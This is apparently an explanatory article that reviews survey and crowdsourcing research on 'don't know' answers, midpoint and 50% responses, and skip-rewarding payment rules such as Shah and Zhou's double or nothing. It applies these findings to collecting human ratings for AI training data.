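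$$c = m - d\,r\,(m - 0.5), \qquad \text{so} \qquad r = \frac{m-c}{d\,(m-0.5)}$$

With the rounded averages, $m$ is about 68.3%, $c$ is 67.3% and $d$ is 15%, which makes $r$ about 36%. Elkjær and Wlezien estimate $r$ at 37%, ranging from 73% among the least informed to 4% among the best informed. On this estimate, both accounts are partly right, and most people who would press "don't know" have an opinion.

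The figure is very imprecise because it rests on the one-point shift, which has a $p$-value of 0.12 and is compatible with anything from slightly below zero to a little over two points. By the same formula, the share of coin-flippers could be anywhere from none to about four fifths. The contrast between well and poorly informed people is more believable than the average, because it appeared on several questions and Elkjær and Wlezien had predicted it before collecting the data.

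The assumption that people guess at random also matters for training. If a rater who can't judge two answers must pick one and guesses at random, her labels average out to 0.5, which does the same harm as coding "can't tell" as 0.5. If she picks by some cue instead, such as length or tone, the model learns to reward that cue. The estate tax result gives some reason to suspect that people use cues. About 56% of the least informed people said "don't know" to that question, so even if all of them had guessed at random, the balance would have shifted by only about six points, but it shifted by ten. The extra four points may be sampling error, or some of these people may have leaned towards keeping the tax for reasons unrelated to any settled view of it.

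One respondent answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax, then got the same question again without that option and wrote to the researchers that the second answer should count as "forced and therefore invalid".

### Harder questions in ten countries

Results from the eight American questions suggest that the effect of offering "don't know" depends on how much knowledge a question requires. In *How Explicit "I Don't Know" Options Affect Survey Responses*, Ghassim tested this in 2021 on more than 32,000 people in ten countries, including Egypt, Indonesia, Colombia and France. The questions ranged from how interested people were in world politics, which takes no knowledge, to where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. The option increased non-answers more when questions were more demanding, and most for knowledge questions. Ghassim concludes that the option causes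 some satisficing but becomes more useful as questions get harder.

A developer who worries about satisficing could keep the "don't know" option and ask people who choose it to reconsider. In the same survey, half of the respondents saw a prompt if they tried to leave a question blank, and they had to confirm that they wanted to skip it. As Ghassim (2025) reports in *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses*, the prompt cut non-answers by about a fifth on four of six questions, and the share of correct answers to the monetary fund question didn't change. The unchanged share is only weak evidence that the extra answers weren't guesses. Few people left questions blank to begin with, so the prompt added less than one answer per hundred respondents, and overall accuracy would barely have moved even if all the extra answers had been guesses.

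### Ignorance in the middle of the scale

When a rating scale has a middle option but no "don't know", many people who would have answered "don't know" choose the middle. Pew Research Center's *How Adding a 'Don't Know' Response Option Can Affect Cross-National Survey Results* (2023) describes split ballots on online panels in the United States and Australia. Australians rated several aspects of China on a five-point scale from "the best" to "the worst", and a random half could also answer "not sure". Offering "not sure" reduced "average" ratings of Chinese entertainment from 40% to 27% and of Chinese universities from 47% to 33%. The shares giving other ratings changed little.

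Pew Research Center asked Americans how much confidence they had in Narendra Modi, India's prime minister. When the survey didn't let people answer that they had never heard of him, 34% said "some confidence" and 42% "not too much". When it did, those shares fell by 14 and 17 points, while "a lot of confidence" and "no confidence at all" stayed about the same. Satisficing alone can't easily explain this, because "never heard of this person" is a specific statement about oneself. Many people seem to have expressed moderate confidence, or a moderate lack of it, in somebody they didn't know. Pew now leans towards offering the option in its online international surveys, although the experiment hardly changed how countries compared.

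A split ballot shows how many people leave the middle answer, but not what those who still choose it mean by it. Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2010), in *Middle Alternatives Revisited*, asked people who chose the middle answer what they meant. In 2008, interviewers in Britain asked each of about 3,100 people one of three questions: how satisfied they were with the European Commission, how important it was for Britain to lead in nanotechnology, or whether the advantages of genetically modified food outweighed the dangers. Each question had five answers, with "neither/nor" in the middle. The answer cards did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded it if someone volunteered it.

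Anyone who chose "neither/nor" got a follow-up question about why, with three possible answers:

- "I don't really have an opinion on this issue"
- "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue"
- "Neither of the above"

Only 13% of the people who gave a middle answer about the European Commission said their opinion really was in the middle, compared with 16% for nanotechnology and 25% for genetically modified food. After the researchers also classified the explanations of people who chose "neither of the above", they found that between three quarters and nine tenths of the "neither/nor" answers came from people with no opinion.

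Sturgis and colleagues call these answers "face-saving don't knows". People who feel they ought to have an opinion can pick the middle option to avoid admitting that they don't have one. Consistent with this, graduates had roughly two to three times the odds of people without qualifications of hiding a non-answer in the middle rather than volunteering "don't know". This fits poorly with the satisficing account, which predicts shortcuts mainly from people with less education.

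Putting "don't know" on the card didn't help when the researchers tried it with a new sample. On the European Commission, "don't know" answers rose from 24% to 31%, but "neither/nor" stayed at about 24%, and most people who chose it still had no opinion. On genetically modified food, neither figure changed much.

Offering "don't know" drew answers away from the middle of the scale in Australia but not in Britain. The questions and scales differed, so any explanation is tentative, but the presence of an interviewer may be the main reason. The British respondents had to admit their ignorance to an interviewer in person, while nearly all of the Australians answered alone on a screen. Krosnick and colleagues' finding that people choose "no opinion" more often when they answer in secret is consistent with this explanation.

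The follow-up question may overcount non-answers, because a satisficer with a mild view might say "I don't really have an opinion" just to end the matter. The three topics were also deliberately obscure, so hidden non-answers are probably rarer on familiar ones. Even if the true share were half as large, it would be a mistake to read the midpoint as a moderate opinion. If a developer asks raters to score a medical reply from 1 to 5 and averages the results, many raters who couldn't judge the reply will count as having found it mediocre.

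### Does "don't know" hide knowledge?

Nobody can check whether a person who says "don't know" to an opinion question really has no view, but if the question is factual, researchers can press her for an answer and see whether it is right. Political scientists have done this with quizzes about politics, because they disagreed about how to score them.

Jeffery Mondak argued that such quizzes underestimate what people know. Two people may each be fairly sure of an answer, but the bold one gives it and scores a point, while the cautious one says "don't know" and scores nothing. The score then measures personality as well as knowledge. *Developing Valid Knowledge Scales* (Mondak, 2001) compared ways of handling "don't know" in two surveys, and Mondak came to recommend not offering it. A web experiment by Miller and Orr partly supports him, since people scored higher when the option was absent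 than when the researchers either encouraged or discouraged its use.

Some guesses are right by luck, so a higher score doesn't prove that people know more. Suppose 40 out of 100 people know the answer to a question with four options. If all 100 must answer, 15 of the other 60 guess correctly, and the score is 55%. If "don't know" is available and 48 of the 60 choose it, three of the remaining 12 guess correctly. The score falls to 43%, but 83% of the answers given are correct. Ghassim found this pattern across the ten countries. With the option, people gave fewer correct answers overall, but a higher share of the answers they gave were correct.

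The pattern fits the view that "don't know" mostly removes guesses, but it doesn't rule out Mondak's. If eight of the 40 people who know the answer also pressed "don't know", the score would fall further, to 35%, and accuracy among those who answer would still be about 80%. A better test is to ask the people who said "don't know" for their best guess. Sturgis, Allum and Smith (2008), in *An Experiment on the Measurement of Political Knowledge in Surveys*, did that and found that the guesses were no better than chance. Luskin and Bullock (2011), in *"Don't Know" Means "Don't Know"*, ran a randomised experiment with live interviewers and similarly found no evidence that people were hiding knowledge.

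Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. They got the same result on an academic election survey and Google Surveys, but not on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, where workers did conceal knowledge by answering "don't know". The Mechanical Turk result is the most relevant to people who label data. Brown and Pope attribute the difference to experience. Clients on Mechanical Turk use attention checks and other quality controls, so workers learn to avoid mistakes, which they can do by answering "don't know".

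Forced guesses can also be wrong in a consistent direction. In American surveys, Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions. John Bullock, Luskin's co-author, says in Northwestern IPR's *How Does Partisanship Shape Voters' Perception of the Facts?* that this gap "collapses" when people get even slight encouragement to say "I don't know". Random guessing would not have produced a gap, so people who don't know the answer apparently guess what suits their party. Raters who can't assess a politically charged reply may do the same.

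### From survey respondents to paid raters

Most of these experiments ask about opinions, which have no correct answers to check against, so Krosnick and colleagues had to rely on consistency, and Elkjær and Wlezien on confidence and small shifts in the balance of opinion. A developer can use a stronger test for factual questions, such as whether a reply about ibuprofen contains a false claim. She can ask raters who press "unsure" for their best guess on items that a pharmacist has already labelled. If they are right about as often as random guessing would be, they didn't know the answer. If they do clearly better, some of them had estimates such as "probably not" when they pressed "unsure". For questions of taste, such as which of two poems is better, she has to rely on indirect evidence, as the pollsters did.

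Pay is the other large difference. Survey respondents usually receive a fixed reward or nothing, so skipping a question saves them effort and costs them no money. Raters often earn money per label and may lose work if a client rejects their labels. Depending on the terms, that could make them guess when they should skip or skip when they should answer, and we can't predict from the surveys how often either would happen. Raters also judge many similar items in a row, so the fatigue that Krosnick and colleagues found late in an interview may well be worse for them.

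Some findings should carry over because they concern the form more than the reward. A rater who is allowed to leave an item blank probably won't do so unless she sees a button for it. The number of people who press the button also helps indicate how confident the others are. Graham (2021), in *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, examined 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of "don't know" answers explained about half of the variation in the other respondents' average confidence. If a third of raters press "unsure" on an item, a developer should suspect that the other two thirds are less sure than usual.

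Face-saving may be a bigger problem with raters than with the public. Sturgis and colleagues found it mostly among educated and interested people, and developers hire expert raters because they are supposed to know the subject. A doctor who can't follow one of two replies about a rare drug might call them "about equally good" rather than admit it. The developer could send a random sample of such ties back and ask whether the replies were equally good or the rater couldn't tell. A percentage scale would still need this check, because raters who can't tell could choose "50%" just as they could choose "neither/nor".

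## Survey questions about probability, and the meaning of "50%"

A scale from 0 to 100 should help separate low probability from ignorance, since a rater who means "probably not" can answer 10%. Survey researchers have asked the public such questions since the early 1990s, such as how likely people think they are to live to 75. But people who have no estimate are still asked for a number, and many of them seem to answer 50.

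### Too many fifties

The US Health and Retirement Study interviews thousands of Americans over 50 every two years and asks them to estimate the probability of various events. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, gives the share of people who answered exactly 50 to some of its questions. The figure was 32% for double-digit inflation within ten years, about a quarter for a major depression, and between 21% and 25% for a rise in share prices and for living to 75.

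An answer of 50% can be sensible, especially to a question about share prices. It is less sensible when people aged 85 or over are asked about their chance of living at least another ten years, yet *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* (Hudomiet and Willis, 2012) found that 16% of that age group gave it.

Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined the same surplus of 50% answers in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They argued that people say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea, and turn the phrase into 50 when asked for a number. In two studies, the surplus vanished when people could choose from a scale that listed the possible answers. Somebody who really believes that the chance is 50% can pick 50 from a list as easily as she can write it down, so Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin concluded that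 the open-ended format had produced the surplus. They called having no idea "epistemic uncertainty", a term that Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also used in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability* (2000).

Bruine de Bruin and Carman later tested other question formats in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018). They asked a representative Dutch sample about their chances of dying, catching flu and other health events. Respondents were randomly assigned an open-ended question, a visual line from 0% to 100%, or the same line with a magnifier that appeared after they clicked. Both lines reduced answers of exactly 0, 50 and 100, especially among people who were bad with numbers. The drop in 50s probably wasn't just due to the difficulty of clicking on exactly 50, because it also occurred with the magnifier, which should make that easier.

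A better format doesn't give a respondent an estimate she lacks, though. If she clicks on 35 instead of writing 50, the surplus of 50s disappears from the chart, but her non-answer is harder to find. The Dutch results are mildly reassuring, because where the formats differed, answers on the visual lines seemed to predict health and behaviour slightly better. *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a British study, is less reassuring. Many participants put the chance that an infected person with no risk factors would die at around 5–20%, which is far too high. The researchers blamed dread and news coverage, but also suspected that for many people an average risk "feels like" 50%, or the middle of a slider.

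### Asking what the 50 meant

The simplest way to find out what people mean by 50 is to ask them. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2012) asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, then to say whether each number was a good estimate or they didn't know the chances. People were more likely to say they didn't know after answering 50 than after giving any other number. Those with little education or poor numeracy answered 50 more often, apparently because they more often didn't know the chances.

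The study also compared the numbers people gave for their chance of dying with their age and health. That chance should rise with age and illness, so real estimates should too. The numbers that people explained as "don't know" correlated less strongly with age, disease and visits to specialists. This is better evidence than the explanations alone, since a modest person might say "don't know" about a good estimate.

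The Health and Retirement Study now has its own follow-up question for people who give a 50% chance of living to 75. Interviewers ask whether they think they are about equally likely to die before 75 or live beyond it, or are "just unsure about the chances". Hudomiet and Willis report that about two thirds say they are just unsure. In the 2008 survey, interviewers asked the same follow-up question about share prices. Of 15,727 people, 3,399 answered 50%, and 62% of those (2,124) said they were unsure.

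Gouret reached a similar figure without asking people to explain their answers, using a different survey from 1999 to 2001. People estimated the lowest and highest amounts that a $1,000 investment might be worth in a year, and then the chance that it would be worth more than certain amounts. Suppose a woman says the lowest is $950 and the highest is $1,200. She should then say that the chance of it being worth over $900 is close to 100%, and Gouret allows anything from 90% up. If she says 50%, she contradicts her $950 minimum so badly that Gouret calls the 50 uninformative. By this test, at least 55% to 70% of the 50s were uninformative, depending on the wave of the survey.

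The resemblance to 62% is weaker evidence than it looks. The test counted a 50 as uninformative whenever the survey's first amount fell outside the person's own range, because her answer should then have been at least 40 points higher or lower. It left all other 50s unclassified. The 55% to 70% is therefore the share of 50s for which the first amount happened to fall outside the person's range.

Gouret also found that between 35% and 40% of the answers that failed the test were numbers other than 50, mostly multiples of ten. The Health and Retirement Study would have missed these answers because it asks its follow-up question only when people say 50.

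### How far the average moves

Suppose 1,000 people estimate their chance of getting a rare disease. Of these, 200 answer 50%, and the other 800 answer 5% on average. If 62% of those 200 answers are non-answers, as in the share-price question, then 124 people had no estimate and 76 meant 50%.

| What the analyst does with the 50s | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | (800 × 5 + 200 × 50) / 1,000 | 14% |
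| Drops the 124 non-answers | (800 × 5 + 76 × 50) / 876 | 8.9% |
| Drops all 200 | (800 × 5) / 800 | 5% |

Keeping the non-answers raises the average by more than half, from 8.9% to 14%. In general, if non-answers are a share $s$ of all responses and the real estimates average $m$ per cent, then

$$\text{shift in the average} = s\,(50 - m)$$

Here $s$ is 0.124 and $m$ is 8.9, which gives 5.1 points. If the real estimates averaged 45%, the same 124 people would raise the average by only 0.6 points, and if they averaged 95%, they would lower it by 5.6. The distortion is therefore greatest for very rare and very common events. That matters for safety ratings, because most replies from a well-behaved chatbot break no rule. The median is much less affected than the average here, because it stays among the 800 low answers whether or not the analyst keeps the 50s.

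Dropping all the 50s would also be a mistake if the 76 really meant 50%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?*, looked at redistributing the excess 50s over the scale. That keeps everyone in the data, but it assigns a probability to people who may not have one in mind.

### A range instead of a number

Some answers of 50% are rounded estimates rather than exact beliefs or non-answers. *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2018) compared each person's answers to all of the Health and Retirement Study's probability questions between 2002 and 2014. About half of the people gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so they might say 2% but never 52%. Only about 5% did the reverse. The paper proposes replacing each answer with an interval whose width depends on how that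 person tends to round. For example, if someone only ever answers 0, 50 or 100, their 50 could mean anything from 25% to 75%.

For the 2016 survey, the same three economists wrote questions to elicit the interval directly. They asked 1,255 people without dementia for the percent chance that they would develop it. The interviewer then asked whether the number was exact or rounded, and people who had rounded could give either a more exact number or a range. Those who had said "don't know" because they felt uncertain could also give a range. 35% said their first number was exact, 14% replaced a rounded number with a more exact one, and the economists classed 47% as having no precise probability. The median range was 20 points wide, but at least a tenth of the ranges spanned 80 points or more.

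Asking for a range can distinguish answers that would look the same as a single number. *Capturing Richer Information* (2020) proposes having people draw an ellipse on the scale. A small ellipse in the middle means a neutral answer, and one across the whole scale means "don't know". Similarly, a rater who answers "45% to 55%" has judged the evidence to be about balanced, while one who answers "0% to 100%" has no estimate.

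The dementia answers don't fit the idea that 50 is a special sign of ignorance. Of the people who first said 50, 48% turned out to have no precise probability, compared with 54% of those whose first response was neither 0 nor 50 (including people who volunteered a range straight away). The median range was 20 points wide in both groups. Hudomiet and Willis report a similar result from an earlier survey by Manski and Molinari, in which people who answered 50 didn't give clearly wider ranges than those who answered 10 or 15.

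One possible reason for the conflict is that people can have an estimate and still call themselves "unsure". A woman who says 50, but would say "40% to 60%" if she could, may well tell an interviewer that she is unsure about the chances. The Health and Retirement Study's usual follow-up also has no comparison group, since it never asks people who said 30 whether they are unsure. Bruine de Bruin and Carman did ask everyone, and 50 stood out. But they asked about death rather than dementia, and nearly everyone may be vague about dementia, whatever number they give.

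Hudomiet and Willis explain the 50s with a model in which a person has many possible probabilities in mind and reports the one that seems most plausible. If her view is so vague that none stands out, she says 50. A vague view can also peak at 0 or 100, so the model treats those answers as signs of uncertainty too. But in the dementia study, 73% of the people who gave a 0% chance of dementia said they meant exactly that. The model did predict the surplus of 50s in the survival data, which a model based on people reporting their average belief could not.

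### Drifting towards the middle

People who are unsure may also have an estimate but report a number closer to 50. In *Cognitive Uncertainty*, Enke and Graeber (2023) ran experiments on risky choices, beliefs and economic forecasts, and asked participants how sure they were of their decisions. The less sure participants were, the less their decisions responded to the actual probabilities, and the closer those decisions were on average to an intermediate option. Making a problem more complex had the same effect, which suggests that uncertainty causes the shift toward the middle.

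Enke and Graeber recall that in 2011 intelligence officers gave Barack Obama probabilities from 30% to 95% that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. Obama called the odds "50:50".

A simple version of the drift is

$$\text{reported} = (1-\lambda)\,p + 50\lambda$$

where $p$ is the person's estimate in per cent and $\lambda$ is how far she moves towards 50. If all 1,000 people in the disease example believed 5% and each moved a fifth of the way, all of them would report 14%. That is also the average when 800 people say 5% and 200 say 50. An analyst who has only the average can't tell these cases apart, and they need different remedies. Dropping the 50s would help in one case and do nothing in the other, where nobody said 50.

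The same problem affects comparisons with real risks. *Cognition, Optimism, and the Formation of Age-Dependent Survival Beliefs* (Grevenbrock, 2020) estimated each person's actual chance of survival from death records in the Health and Retirement Study. Within an age group, people with a low chance overstated it and people with a high chance understated it. Drift toward the middle could produce that pattern, but so could a group of people who answer 50 whatever their actual chance.

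Drift doesn't explain why so many answers are exactly 50. In an experiment in *Fooling Yourself* (2026), participants estimated probabilities from clues in a story, and some went back to exactly 0.5 after a clue that carried no information. The paper points out that uncertainty of the kind Enke and Graeber describe would explain less extreme answers but not, by itself, answers of exactly 0.5. The experiment didn't measure how uncertain participants were, so it can't show how much uncertainty contributed.

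### "Don't know" and the risk of disease

Some health surveys record "don't know" separately. *"Don't Know" responses to risk perception measures* (Waters, Hay and colleagues, 2013) compared three surveys that asked people about their risk of colorectal cancer. In two national surveys that didn't list "don't know" as an option, 7% to 9% of people gave that answer anyway. In a clinic survey of people from low-income communities, which did list it, 49% chose it for one wording of the question and 69% for another. The surveys also differed in their respondents and questions, so listing the option may explain only part of the gap.

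Waters, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2016), in *"I don't know" my cancer risk*, looked more closely at one of the national surveys. The survey asked people whether, compared with the average person of their age and sex, they were more likely, less likely or about as likely to get cancer. In 2005, 6.9% said they didn't know their risk of colorectal cancer, equivalent to about 14 million American adults. Those who didn't know tended to be older and less educated than the people who gave an answer, and were more often non-white and born abroad.

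Researchers usually leave people who answer "don't know" out of the analysis, as Hay, Orom and colleagues note in *"I don't know" my cancer risk*. The results then describe a better-educated population than the real one. Counting "don't know" as "low risk" would keep these people in, but whether that looks right depends on the behavior being studied. They went for cancer screening less often than people who thought their risk was above average, but about as often as everyone else, so in screening they resembled people who felt safe. But they exercised between 31 and 50 minutes less a week than people who gave an answer, and less even than those who thought their risk was low. Differences in education explained most of this gap, so the figures don't show that not knowing one's risk makes people exercise less.

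Forcing people who don't know to answer can have much the same effect as coding them as low risk. Kiviniemi, Ellis and colleagues (2020), in *'Don't know' responding and estimates of perceived risk*, asked 960 people about four health problems and offered a "don't know" option to a random half of them. In that half, 3.5% to 12.7% of responses were "don't know", depending on the question. For all four problems, the remaining estimates of people's own risk were higher than the estimates from the group without the option. Apparently, people who would have said "don't know" gave lower estimates than the others when they had to answer.

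For a rare disease, a surplus of 50s would have had the opposite effect, raising the estimates of the group without the option. So people with no estimate don't always answer 50%, and no single correction will suit every questionnaire. Kiviniemi and colleagues think that most of the "don't know" answers came from lack of knowledge and few from satisficing. More than a quarter of the people who had the option used it at least once, but only 2.7% used it for more than half of the questions. People who were just trying to finish quickly would probably have used it more.

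People who can't say how likely a risk is may still have a feeling about it. In *Do demographic characteristics moderate differences in don't know responding*, Janssen, Verduyn and Waters start from the finding that people answer "don't know" more often when asked to judge a risk than when asked how they feel about it. A rater might likewise be uneasy about a medical reply without being able to say how likely it is to be wrong.

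### The belief behind the answer

None of these studies could compare an answer with the belief behind it, because nobody can observe the belief. The researchers relied on what people said about their own answers, on whether the answers were consistent with each other, or on how they changed with the format. People may not even have had a belief before they were asked. Hudomiet and Willis say that people put together a probability "on the fly", in less than a minute, from whatever they can recall. A follow-up question may then produce a second guess instead of explaining the first. That could be why about 30% of the people with imprecise views on dementia gave a range that left out their own first number.

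The options in the Health and Retirement Study's follow-up also overlap. The nurse with two conflicting guidelines on ibuprofen could truthfully say both that the two outcomes are equally likely and that she is unsure about the chances.

Real outcomes are useful mostly for checking the answers of groups. Hudomiet and Willis found that predictions from the 2002 answers matched actual survival up to 2010 fairly well for people under 80. We can learn very little from one person's outcome. If a man has a 50% chance of living to 85, his answer of 50 is accurate even if he gave it because he had no idea.

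A developer who has expert labels for a few hundred claims can check a rater's 50s in much the same way as the best guesses of raters who press "unsure". Suppose 10% of all the claims are false. If 10% of the claims that a rater marks as 50% likely to be false are actually false, her 50s carry no information. If about half of them are false, she is probably using 50 as a real estimate. The test fails when about half of all the claims are false, because a 50 that means "I don't know" would then look as accurate as a real estimate.

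## Experiments that let paid raters skip

Suppose a rater earns 10 cents for every claim she labels and nothing for a claim she marks "unsure". She then earns more by guessing than by skipping, even when she knows nothing about the claim. Paying only for correct labels doesn't solve this, since a coin flip on a yes/no question still earns 5 cents on average. If the client also pays 10 cents for "unsure", a rater who wants to do the minimum can choose it every time. The client needs a payment rule under which a rater earns most by answering when she knows and skipping when she doesn't.

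### Double or nothing

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, propose a rule based on test questions to which the client already knows the answers. The client chooses a threshold $T$, the lowest confidence at which she wants a worker to answer, and a top bonus $M$. The rule then works as follows:

1. The client hides $G$ test questions at random among the ordinary ones.
2. The worker's bonus starts at $M T^G$.
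3. For each test question, a correct answer multiplies the bonus by $1/T$, a skip leaves it unchanged, and a wrong answer cuts it to zero.
4. The client pays whatever is left.

With $T = 0.5$, three test questions and a top bonus of 80 cents, the bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each correct answer. A worker who gets two test questions right and skips the third earns 40 cents. If she gets the third one wrong, she earns nothing.

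To see why this makes her skip at the right time, let $b$ be the bonus she expects from the other questions and $p$ her confidence in her best answer to this one. If she skips, she keeps $b$. If this is a test question and she answers, she expects

$$p \cdot \frac{b}{T} + (1-p)\cdot 0 = \frac{p}{T}\, b$$

which is more than $b$ only if $p > T$. At $T = 0.5$, a worker who is 70% confident multiplies her expected bonus by 1.4 if she answers, and one who is 40% confident multiplies it by 0.8. If it isn't a test question, her answer doesn't affect the bonus, so she should always act as if it were one.

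A threshold of 0.5 is useless for yes/no questions, though, because the more likely answer always has at least a 50% chance. Shah and Zhou set $T$ at two thirds when they asked workers whether a photograph showed the Golden Gate Bridge. At that threshold, a rater who thinks there is a 10% chance that a reply contains a false claim should answer "no", since she is 90% confident in that answer. The nurse with two conflicting guidelines should skip, and so should the lay rater who has no idea. The rule separates "probably not" from "I don't know", but not ignorance from balanced evidence. It also discards weaker estimates, since a rater who puts the chance of a false claim at 40% is only 60% confident in "no" and should skip too.

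### Why there is only one such rule

Many payment rules reward workers for skipping when their confidence is below $T$. For example, the client could pay $M/G$ for each correct test answer, $TM/G$ for each skip and nothing for a wrong answer. With the same 80 cents, three questions and $T = 0.5$, a worker would earn an average of 40 cents by flipping a coin on every yes/no question, or 40 cents by skipping them all. Under double or nothing, either approach would earn an average of 10 cents.

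Shah and Zhou rule out the additive version with a condition they call "no free lunch". A worker who answers at least one test question and gets all her test answers wrong must receive the minimum payment. A worker who guesses on several yes/no questions will usually get some right, so the condition usually won't apply to her. Even so, they prove that double or nothing is the only rule that meets this condition and also makes workers skip exactly when their confidence is below $T$.

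The proof starts from the fact that a worker whose confidence is exactly $T$ must be indifferent between answering and skipping. Writing $f$ for the bonus and holding her other responses fixed,

$$T f(\text{right}) + (1-T) f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$$

1. Take a worker who gets one test question wrong and skips the rest. By the no-free-lunch condition, her bonus is zero.
2. Now let her answer one of the questions she skipped. The right-hand side of the equation is zero and bonuses can't be negative, so her bonus is zero whether she gets the new question right or wrong.
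3. Repeating this for each remaining question shows that a single wrong answer always means no bonus.
4. If she makes no mistakes, the equation reduces to $T f(\text{right}) = f(\text{skip})$, so each correct answer must multiply the bonus by $1/T$.

Shah and Zhou prove that a payment rule must give some bonus even to people who skip every question if it is to make workers skip when they don't know the answer. Somebody who earns nothing by skipping has nothing to lose by guessing.

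The rule is harsh on good workers. In one of Shah and Zhou's tasks, which had eight test questions, a worker who answered everything with 95% accuracy would lose the whole bonus about a third of the time. Shah and Zhou argue that this averages out for people who do many small tasks a day. But a worker who dislikes risk will skip more than the client wants. For example, a worker who values money by its square root will answer only when at least 71% confident, even if the client set the threshold $T$ at 0.5. Clients could correct for this if they knew how each worker valued money, but they usually don't.

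### Nine tasks on Mechanical Turk

Shah and Zhou tested their rule in 2013 with nine tasks on Mechanical Turk. Workers identified bridges, dog breeds, flags, textures and heads of state, copied number plates and blurry text, and transcribed audio clips. In each task, 35 people had no skip button and earned a fixed amount per correct test answer, 35 had an "I'm not sure" button and double-or-nothing pay, and 35 also reported how sure they were. This table compares the first two versions of four tasks. The top bonuses are what a worker with a perfect score would earn, in addition to the few cents everybody got.

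| Task | Questions | Test questions | $T$ | Top bonus, fixed rate | Top bonus, double or nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge or not | 21 | 3 | 67% | 15¢ | 20¢ |
| Breed of dog, from ten | 85 | 7 | 50% | 56¢ | 100¢ |
| Continent of a flag | 126 | 8 | 50% | 32¢ | 51¢ |
| Number plate | 18 | 4 | 33% | 40¢ | 50¢ |

Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they answered. But skipping could leave the client with too few labels, so Shah and Zhou also took majority votes among random groups of 3 to 11 workers on the five multiple-choice tasks. In most comparisons, the group's answer was wrong less often when workers could skip, and in many the error rate fell by half or more. The total cost was about the same or lower, despite the higher top bonuses.

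These experiments are good evidence for combining a skip button with the payment rule, but they can't show how much of the improvement came from the rule, because they introduced both at once. A skip button with a fixed fee might have worked nearly as well. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary and say that moderate changes in the payment amounts would probably not have altered the results, since people who see a rule for only a few minutes won't fully work out its incentives.

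The tasks also suited the method, because people who can't read a blurry number plate usually know they can't. A lay rater may be confident and wrong about a drug interaction, and no bonus will make her skip a question she thinks she can answer. Brown and Pope found that Mechanical Turk workers said "don't know" when they had some knowledge, which suggests the opposite problem, that workers who fear mistakes may skip questions they could get right.

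Since skips depend on how hard a question is, Shah and Zhou suggest using the pattern of skips to decide which questions to send to an expert.

### When "unsure" wastes money

If the client pays for skips, every "unsure" spends money that could have bought a label. Ding and Zhou (2016), in *Crowdsourcing with Unsure Option*, worked out when allowing paid skips is worth it. They consider yes/no questions of equal difficulty, decided by majority vote, and assume a label and an "unsure" cost the same.

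Let $a$ be the workers' average accuracy. If everyone answers, the number of responses the client must buy for a reliable majority grows in proportion to $1/(2a-1)^2$. If only workers with accuracy of at least $T$ answer, and they make up a share $\eta$ of the crowd, it grows in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\eta\,(2T-1)^2}$$

A higher threshold improves each label but yields fewer labels. Both crowds below have an average accuracy of 55%. The figures leave out constants, so only the comparison between them matters.

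| Crowd | Cost if everyone answers | Cost if only the better group answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% are right 75% of the time, the rest are guessing | 100 | 20 |
| 10% are right 60% of the time, the rest about 54% | 100 | 250 |

An "unsure" option saves money in the first crowd because it removes random guesses. In the second crowd, it discards many slightly useful labels and keeps a few that are barely better. Ding and Zhou conclude that the option helps when raters' ability varies widely and the threshold is above the crowd's average accuracy, and that the threshold should rise as ability varies more.

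They tested this only on simulated workers, in three crowds with an average accuracy of 52%. Their formula puts the threshold at about 79% in the crowd with the most varied ability and 68% in the least varied. The "unsure" option beat simple voting in all three crowds and saved the most in the most varied one. The simulation allowed for some misplaced confidence, since workers who were nearly always wrong also answered, but workers first had to pass a one-question test that would have removed many of them.

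The assumption of equal difficulty matters for medical claims. If no lay rater can answer a question about a rare drug, the client may pay for 20 "unsure" responses and get no label. Under the model, those responses have no value, but 20 skips on one claim are a good reason to show it to a pharmacist.

### Asking workers how sure they are

A client can ask workers for their confidence as well as a "yes", "no" or "unsure". In Shah and Zhou's bridge task, workers in the third group could mark an answer "absolutely sure" or "moderately sure". An "absolutely sure" answer raised the bonus by 50% if it was right and reduced it to zero if it was wrong. A "moderately sure" answer raised it by 40% or halved it. With these numbers, a worker maximizes the expected bonus by skipping below about 56% confidence, choosing "moderately sure" from there to about 83%, and choosing "absolutely sure" above that.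 Across the tasks, answers marked with more confidence were more often correct.

Li and Varshney (2017), in *Does Confidence Reporting from the Crowd Benefit Crowdsourcing Performance?*, analysed a system in which workers answered simple yes/no questions that together sorted an item into one of several categories. Workers could skip a question, and if they answered it they also reported a level of confidence. The confidence reports didn't make the final classification more accurate, even when each response got the best possible weight in the vote. Li and Varshney recommend offering the skip and leaving out the confidence question.

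This doesn't contradict Shah and Zhou, since a report can be informative about one answer without changing the outcome of a vote. Li and Varshney also judged success by whether the final category was right, so their result doesn't cover developers who need the number itself, such as those who want to train a model on 10% instead of "no".

Skips can also help the client weight the votes, if workers skip honestly. *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option* (2016) gives more weight to people who answer more questions, on the assumption that they skip only when they can't answer reliably. "Greedy" workers who answer everything break that assumption and get the most weight, however little they know. The paper proposes estimating how common these workers are and discarding their answers when that helps.

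### Choosing between kidney patients

Every question in these studies has a correct answer, unlike the questions in the kidney experiments by McElfresh and colleagues, where people could flip a coin instead of choosing a patient.

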